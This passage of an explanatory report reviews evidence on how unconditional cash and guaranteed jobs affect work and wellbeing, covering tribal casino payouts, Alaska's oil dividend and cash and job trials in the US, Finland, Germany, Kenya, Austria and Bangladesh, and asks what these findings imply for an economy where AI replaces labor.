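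The lawyer Gregory Guedel studied tribes in the Pacific Northwest and found that poverty rose between 2000 and 2010 in ten of the 17 that paid casino profits directly to members, but in only two of the seven that did not. He had no comparison group like the Cherokee children's neighbors, tribes that chose to pay out cash may have differed in other ways, and the period ended in a recession. In California, the people interviewed for *Impacts of casinos on key pathways to health* mostly welcomed the money casinos brought their tribes, but some had strong reservations about handing it out to individuals.

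The Shakopee Mdewakanton Sioux Community, a tribe of a few hundred people near Minneapolis, comes closest to a community without paid work. In 2012 The New York Times reported that each adult received about $84,000 a month from the tribe's casinos. Stanley Crooks, the tribe's chairman, told the paper, "We have 99.2 percent unemployment", adding that it was entirely voluntary. The casinos relied on thousands of employees from outside the tribe, much as Kuwait relies on migrant workers. This evidence also comes from a newspaper report, which can't replace a study of how the members and their children fared.

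The Shakopee case suggests that people will stop working almost entirely if the payment is large enough. The Swedish and American lottery studies could not detect this because too few players won that much. It may also matter that the Shakopee members all stopped together, so nobody had to explain to a neighbor why they had no job.

Tribes that share income among their members have the same incentive as Kuwait to limit who belongs. David Wilkins and Shelly Hulse Wilkins, who study tribal government, counted nearly 80 tribes that had removed members, and some of the best-known cases involved casino tribes. Many of these disputes concern ancestry or old political feuds, so money cannot explain all of them.

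### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid a yearly dividend to almost all its residents, including children, since 1982. The money comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which the state created in 1976 to invest part of its oil income. By 2025 the fund was worth more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident. To qualify, a person must have lived in the state for a full calendar year and intend to stay. Alaska first planned to pay more to people who had lived there longer, but the US Supreme Court struck that plan down in 1982.

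The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied how Alaska's dividend affected work. To estimate what would have happened without it, they used a weighted mix of other states whose employment had closely followed Alaska's before payments began in 1982. They found that through 2014 the dividend had no effect on the share of people with a job, but raised the share working part-time by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%.

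Jones and Marinescu suggest that two effects canceled out. Some people worked less because they had more money, but dividends also brought more customers to local businesses such as shops and restaurants, which hired more people. They found some evidence for this, since employment seemed to fall in industries that sell outside the state but not in those that serve Alaskans. The evidence is only suggestive, partly because Alaska also went through an oil boom and a crash in the 1980s, which no mix of other states could fully reproduce.

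If the explanation is right, Alaska is a poorer guide to an automated economy than it appears from its employment figures. Extra spending created jobs there because businesses needed people to serve customers. Businesses with labor-replacing AI would meet the same demand with machines, so only the first effect would remain.

The dividend was also far too small to live on. It has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000 a person each year, or $4,000 to $8,000 for a family of four. Still, Matthew Berman and Random Reamey estimated in 2016 that it kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans out of poverty each year. Brett Watson and colleagues found that police dealt with 14% more substance-abuse incidents on the day after the payment and 10% more over the following four weeks, while property crime fell by 8%.

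### The fight over its size

For more than thirty years Alaska paid the dividend by a formula that set aside about half of the fund's average yearly earnings and divided it equally. When the government asked voters in 1999 whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, more than 80% said no.

Alaska stopped following the formula in 2016, when oil prices had collapsed and the state was short of money. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend that year, so each person received $1,022 instead of roughly twice that. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the dividend needs the legislature's approval each year, like any other spending. In 2018 legislators began using the fund's earnings to pay for government as well, and limited the yearly withdrawal to about 5% of the fund's value.

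Since then, the dividend has competed directly with schools, roads and the police for money. Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, and the fund now supplies more of the government's unrestricted revenue than oil does. Following the old formula in 2025 would have cost about $2.5 billion of the roughly $3.8 billion withdrawn from the fund. The legislature settled on $1,000 a person, one of the smallest ever after inflation. In 2022, an election year with high oil prices, it paid $3,284.

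Politicians have also tried cutting services to fund the dividend. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore it in full. The next year he vetoed more than $400 million of spending, including 41% of the state's support for its university. Opponents began a campaign to remove him from office, and he restored some of the funding. He again proposed the full dividend, about $3,600 a person, for the budget year that began in July 2026. That would have taken more than $1 billion from the state's savings.

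Economists at the University of Alaska Anchorage calculated in 2016 that cutting the dividend would take a larger share of income from poor households than any of the taxes they considered. Cutting each dividend by $1,000 takes $4,000 from a family of four, whether its income is $30,000 or $300,000. Legislators have nevertheless cut the dividend every year since and introduced no income tax. Wealthier Alaskans have good reason to prefer this, since most of them would lose more from an income tax than from a smaller dividend.

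Advocates of universal basic capital often cite Alaska's Permanent Fund, but Alaskans do not own shares in it. Their dividend depends on the legislature's approval each year, and legislators have not followed the formula in state law for a decade. Alaskans with jobs can absorb a smaller dividend, but people who relied on the fund for their whole income could not.

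## Controlled trials of guaranteed income and guaranteed jobs

In a controlled trial, researchers set the size and duration of the payments in advance, choose recipients at random and compare them with similar people who receive little or nothing. Researchers have no such control over lottery prizes or the payments that Alaska's legislators approve for residents. Trials can also give one group a job and another group the same money without the job, a comparison that windfalls don't provide.

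### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

The best-documented American trial took place in and around Dallas and Chicago. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund, designed it, and *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports its effects on work. Two local charities enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with household incomes of at most three times the federal poverty line. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. The payments had no conditions, and participants did not have to answer the researchers' questions, though 96% answered the last main survey. Household income averaged $29,900 before the trial, so the larger payment added about 40%.

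Recipients were 3.9 percentage points less likely than the control group to have a job and worked one to two hours a week less, and their partners cut back by about as much. For every dollar a household received, it earned about 29 cents less. That is well below the 52 cents in the American lottery study and close to the Swedish figure of 33 cents. The participants were younger and poorer than most lottery winners, and within the trial, too, people with higher incomes reduced their earnings more.

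Nearly all of the fall in hours came from people who had no job, because they had left one or were taking longer to find one. Few low-paid jobs let people choose their hours, and 44% of the participants who were working when the trial began wanted to work more or fewer hours than they did. Periods without a job lasted 7.8 months on average in the control group and 0.8 months longer among recipients.

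Participants recorded their days in a phone app, and most of the extra time went to leisure. Time spent on childcare, exercise and self-improvement barely changed, although advocates of basic income hope that people with more security will study or look after relatives. Recipients' jobs were no better than the control group's, although advocates also hope that people will hold out for better ones. The data rule out an average pay gain of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but the number who did so did not clearly rise. People in their twenties may have studied more, though the difference could be due to chance.

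The drop in work grew during the three years but narrowed as the last payment approached, when recipients also searched more for jobs. They were evidently preparing for the payments to end.

Recipients saved little of the money. In surveys, they reported spending about $300 a month more than the control group, mostly on everyday goods and services. Vivalt and colleagues think the true figure was much higher, because surveys usually miss some spending and recipients finished the trial with no more wealth than the control group, and possibly slightly more debt.

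Recipients were happier and less stressed in the first year. By the second year the difference had largely gone, and by the third they rated their lives no better than the control group did. Physical health did not improve either, even on blood tests. The life satisfaction results need not contradict the Swedish lottery study, in which the gain lasted for more than a decade but was small for the money. At the Swedish rate, $36,000 would raise life satisfaction by less than 0.03 points out of 10, too little for a survey of 3,000 people to detect.

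The payments did little for children. Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*, found that parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely. But the parents also reported more developmental problems and stress in their children, perhaps because they were watching more carefully, and the children did no better at school. Cherokee children gained more from six years of casino payments than from two, so this trial's three years of payments may be too short to judge the effects.

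David Broockman and others on the research team found no change in recipients' political preferences or participation. But recipients came to value work more than the control group did, and to think less of people who do not work. This matters because a society in which most people do no paid work would need new attitudes to work.

Smaller American trials have mostly found smaller effects. Baby's First Years gave 400 low-income mothers $333 a month, starting soon after they gave birth, and found no effect on their employment. A program in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that paid $400 a month for nine months also found no effect on employment. In Compton, California, where payments averaged $450 a month for two years, recipients' other income fell moderately.

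Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in a review for the American Enterprise Institute, used a Stanford list of guaranteed income programs that includes any program of regular, unconditional cash, whether or not it chose recipients at random. A long list of pilots that found no effect can mislead, because a pilot with about a hundred recipients can easily be too small to detect a fall in employment of four percentage points.

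### Finland and Germany

Trials in other countries differ in whom they paid and how much:

| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Length | Effect on paid work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | 1,000 people on low incomes | $1,000 a month | 3 years | Employment down 3.9 points |
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month | 2 years | No change in year one, about six more days in year two |
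| Germany | 122 people living alone | €1,200 a month | 3 years | No change in employment |
| Kenya | Every adult in 124 villages | About $23 a month | 2 or 12 years | No fall overall, more self-employment |

Finland's government wanted to know whether unemployed people would work more if they did not lose their benefits when they took a job. In 2017 and 2018 it paid a tax-free €560 a month to 2,000 people aged 25 to 58 who had been receiving unemployment benefits. Participation was mandatory, so the group was not limited to people who liked the idea. The payment was about the same as the benefit it replaced, but recipients kept it if they found a job and no longer had to prove they were looking for one.

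The economists Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen found no significant change in employment in the first year, although taking a job now paid much better. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the control group, but the government had meanwhile tightened the rules for everyone else on benefits, which may account for some of the difference. Recipients rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the control group, but the gap is uncertain because only 31% of recipients and 20% of the control group answered that survey. If the gap is real, money is unlikely to explain it, because recipients without a job were little richer than before. They may have been more satisfied because, like the long-term unemployed Germans who reached pension age, they no longer had to prove that they wanted work.

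Germany's trial tested something closer to a basic income for people who already earned a living. From June 2021 to May 2024, 122 people received €1,200 a month, funded by about 140,000 private donors, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. Another 1,580 people formed the control group. Participants lived alone, were aged 21 to 40 and earned €1,100 to €2,600 a month (The Brussels Times' *Those receiving basic income do not work less*).

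Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Income and Labor Supply*, found that recipients went on working about 40 hours a week. They found no effect on whether people had a job, but a slight rise in training and education. They also saw a small shift to part-time work, which could be due to chance. If the shift was real, the government would lose revenue equal to about 7.5% of the payment, or €90 a month for each recipient. The trial had too few recipients to reliably detect a fall in employment like the American one.

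*Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports that mental health and life satisfaction improved significantly, unlike in the United States. Recipients also gave nearly 8% of the money to charity or to friends and family. More than two million people had applied to take part, so some of the control group may have felt they had lost a lottery and rated their lives lower as a result. The American trial, by contrast, had promised applicants only "$50 or more".

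### Whole villages in Kenya

These trials paid scattered individuals, so they could not show what happens when everyone in a community gets the money. GiveDirectly, an American charity that sends cash to poor people, has tested this in western Kenya since 2018. It pays every adult in 44 villages about 75 cents a day for twelve years. It paid every adult in another 80 villages the same daily amount for two years, and gave adults in 71 villages the two-year total at once. Another 100 villages received nothing.

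Abhijit Banerjee, Tavneet Suri and colleagues, including two founders of the charity, compared the villages after about two years. People had not worked less overall. Many had moved from working for others to running small businesses, and the villages had more shops and other firms, which earned more. Villages that expected twelve years of payments gained more businesses than villages that expected two, although both had so far received the same amount. The lump sum also did better than the two-year payment. The length of the promise affected how people used the money, because those with a longer one could pool their payments and take turns investing.

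An earlier GiveDirectly trial measured how cash payments affected local prices. It gave a single payment of about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households, and randomly varied which of 653 villages took part. The payments equaled more than 15% of a year's output in the area. Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues found in 2022 that prices rose by only about 0.1% on average, and that neighbors who received nothing also spent more. They estimated that each dollar given raised local income by about $2.50. Shops and mills had been half idle and could serve more customers at little extra cost.

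The team later collected records of more than 100,000 births and found that infant deaths had fallen by 48%. More women gave birth with medical help. Mothers also worked much less in late pregnancy and just after the birth, and this drop in work was part of the benefit.

Kenya's results are the best evidence that a payment to a whole community need not cause inflation or idleness. But the villagers were very poor and could have put more money and labor to use. A little cash let them buy a sewing machine or stock for a shop and work for themselves. In an economy where AI replaces labor, a new shopkeeper would compete with machines that could do the same work for less.

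### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service of Lower Austria offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl. The municipality now includes the village of Marienthal, where researchers had timed unemployed men crossing the street ninety years earlier. Kasy and Lehner helped design the program and measured its results in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025).

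Anyone who had been unemployed for at least nine months could join. After about eight weeks of training, participants took either a subsidized job with an ordinary employer or a post in a new social enterprise. Both paid at least the minimum wage for the occupation, around €1,500 a month. Staff matched the jobs to people's health, hours and interests. The enterprise employed carpenters, tailors and gardeners, who restored furniture and kept a vegetable garden where residents could pick food for free. A 60-year-old with several degrees, who had sent out more than 600 job applications in three years, documented the history of Marienthal for the local museum. Participants could refuse a job without losing their benefits, but everyone offered one after the training accepted it.

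Kasy and Lehner sorted the first 62 participants into 31 similar pairs and drew lots within each pair to decide who would start four months earlier. In February 2021, when only the early group had jobs, its members averaged €1,280 a month in income, compared with €888 for those still waiting. The early group also reported fewer money worries, more to do and more recognition from other people. The other latent functions of work, which are structure in the day, social contact and shared purpose, improved too, but only 43 people answered the survey and these improvements could be due to chance. Anxiety, depression and physical health did not clearly change in these first months.

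Kasy and Lehner also compared participants with long-term unemployed people in three similar towns and found that most of the early gains remained a year later. Long-term unemployment in the area nearly disappeared. Short-term unemployment did not rise, so the new jobs do not seem to have pushed other people out of theirs. The employment service spent €1,092 a month on each eligible person, compared with €850 in the other towns. The difference was fairly small because the service saved most of the benefits it would otherwise have paid.

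The trial cannot separate the effect of the job from the effect of the extra money, since participants were almost €400 a month better off. Kasy and Lehner doubt that the money explains such large gains and point out that trials of cash in rich countries have had little effect on wellbeing. Their argument is reasonable, but an extra €400 is a lot to someone living on €888 a month.

### The same money with and without work

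Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, studied Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. About 780,000 Rohingya fled there from Myanmar in late 2017 and have lived in camps since. They may not legally take ordinary jobs. Among the adults in the study, only 11% had worked in the previous month, and 78% had symptoms of depression. Many spent their days at tea stalls, praying, napping or sitting idle for hours.

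The researchers divided 745 people into three groups for eight weeks:

- A control group received 50 taka a week, about 60 cents, for answering a short survey.
- A cash group received 450 taka a week for the same survey, roughly enough to double what a person could consume.
- A work group earned 450 taka a week on average for about three days' work.

The job was to walk around the neighborhood four times a day and mark on a picture sheet what fifteen neighbors were doing. It took about two and a half hours a day. Supervisors checked the sheets and could withhold pay for repeated mistakes. The researchers explained that aid organizations needed the information.

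Paid work improved an index of wellbeing, which combines depression, stress, life satisfaction and similar measures, by 0.21 units. The same money without work improved it by 0.06 units, which could be due to chance. People with the job were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed than the control group. They also reported fewer days of illness and did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which are hard to fake to please a researcher.

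After the eight weeks, the researchers offered workers one more week at various wages, including none. About 70% were willing to work unpaid. About 55% still chose unpaid work when they could instead receive 200 taka, as much as the average participant had in savings, for answering a brief survey. Nearly all of those who agreed to work did so.

Hussam and colleagues then looked for the reason. Workers talked to only slightly more people than the cash group did, and their days otherwise looked much the same. Giving some workers a calendar of their working days made no difference, and those who had been most idle gained no more than the others. The clearest change was that workers, especially men, felt more valuable to their families. Men who received only cash felt slightly less valuable than before, while women felt more valuable with either work or cash.

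These results support part of Jahoda's theory. As in the survey of unemployed Australians, status mattered but social contact did not. However, the job lasted only eight weeks and may have felt new throughout, and the employer was unusually easygoing in a place where almost nobody had a job. Only women whose husbands allowed it took part. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the numbers elsewhere.

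### Why people work less if work is good for them

The cash trials suggest that people mostly keep their jobs when they need the pay less, and the Rohingya trial suggests that a job benefits people beyond its pay. These findings support each other, because far more people would have quit if work were only a way of getting money.

It is harder to explain why the Americans who cut back chose leisure and seemed no worse for it. Vivalt and colleagues conclude that people value time away from work. Another possible explanation is that the trials tested different amounts of work. The refugees went from no work to about seven and a half hours a week, close to the eight hours that brought most of the mental health benefit in Kamerāde's British survey. An American who goes from 40 hours to 38 keeps all of that benefit.

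Some Americans did stop working altogether, though, and the type of job probably mattered. A job can be worth more or less than its wage, depending on the person. The researchers in Bangladesh and the staff in Gramatneusiedl designed jobs to be useful and bearable, while the Americans had the jobs available in a low-wage market, where employers set the hours and sometimes cancel shifts at short notice.

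These findings would be less relevant if paid jobs no longer existed. Economists worry about falls in employment because somebody has to produce things, but a fall of four percentage points would not reduce output if machines did the producing. The fact that most people keep their jobs is also weak evidence about people who could not have one. The cash trials' evidence on wellbeing would still apply, and it is discouraging in the United States and better in Germany.

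The job trials suggest that work has benefits a basic income would not provide, and that a society could create some of them with invented tasks. The refugees' task existed only because of the trial, and it still helped them. Kuwait's sinecures seem to do much less for their holders, many of whom don't show up for work. The difference may be that someone checked the refugees' work and told them who needed it. It is unclear whether that would still help people who knew that a camera could count their neighbors better. The refugees' willingness to work for nothing is more encouraging because it suggests that unpaid activities could provide some of the same benefits, though these volunteers had already spent eight weeks as paid workers.

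### What no trial can test

No trial has offered a permanent guarantee. A 30-year-old who gave up a job in the Texas trial knew that the payments would stop at 33. The $36,000 they received was about a seventh of the present value of $1,000 a month for fifty years, discounted at 4%. Participants rushed to find jobs near the end, which suggests that some would have stayed out of work if the money had continued. Kenyan villagers promised twelve years of payments behaved differently from those promised two, but even twelve years is a fraction of a working life.

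A trial, like a lottery, is too small to change wages. It also can't show how much landlords in crowded cities would raise rents if every tenant had an extra $1,000 a month. The Kenyan villages come closest to testing these effects, but they could buy goods from towns where nobody received payments, while a whole country can buy from outside only through imports.

Paying $1,000 a month to every American aged 16 or over would cost about $3.3 trillion a year, well over half of what the federal government collects in taxes. Donors provided most of the money for the trials in Texas, Illinois, Germany and Kenya, so nobody nearby paid higher taxes to fund them, and the trials could not measure how taxpayers would respond. The Kenyan estimate of $2.50 of income for each dollar also does not apply to a national scheme, because donors brought new money into the area, while a government would mostly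 move money from one resident to another.

Attitudes to work take longer to change than any trial lasts. Recipients in every trial outside the refugee camps lived in societies that expected healthy adults to work, and the American recipients came to hold that expectation more strongly. A generation that grew up with the payment might study less or feel no shame about not having a job. To find out, researchers would have to follow children into adulthood in a place where most adults had no job.

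Finally, participants in a trial do not depend on politicians in the way that citizens would under a permanent program. The organizers set the amount and the end date in advance, and recipients do not have to defend them at an election. Ontario's trial lacked this protection because the provincial government ran it. In 2017 it began to offer about 4,000 people on low incomes a guaranteed income for three years. A new government canceled the trial in the summer of 2018, although the governing party had said before the election that it would let the trial finish. The last payments went out in March 2019, and the researchers never completed their study.
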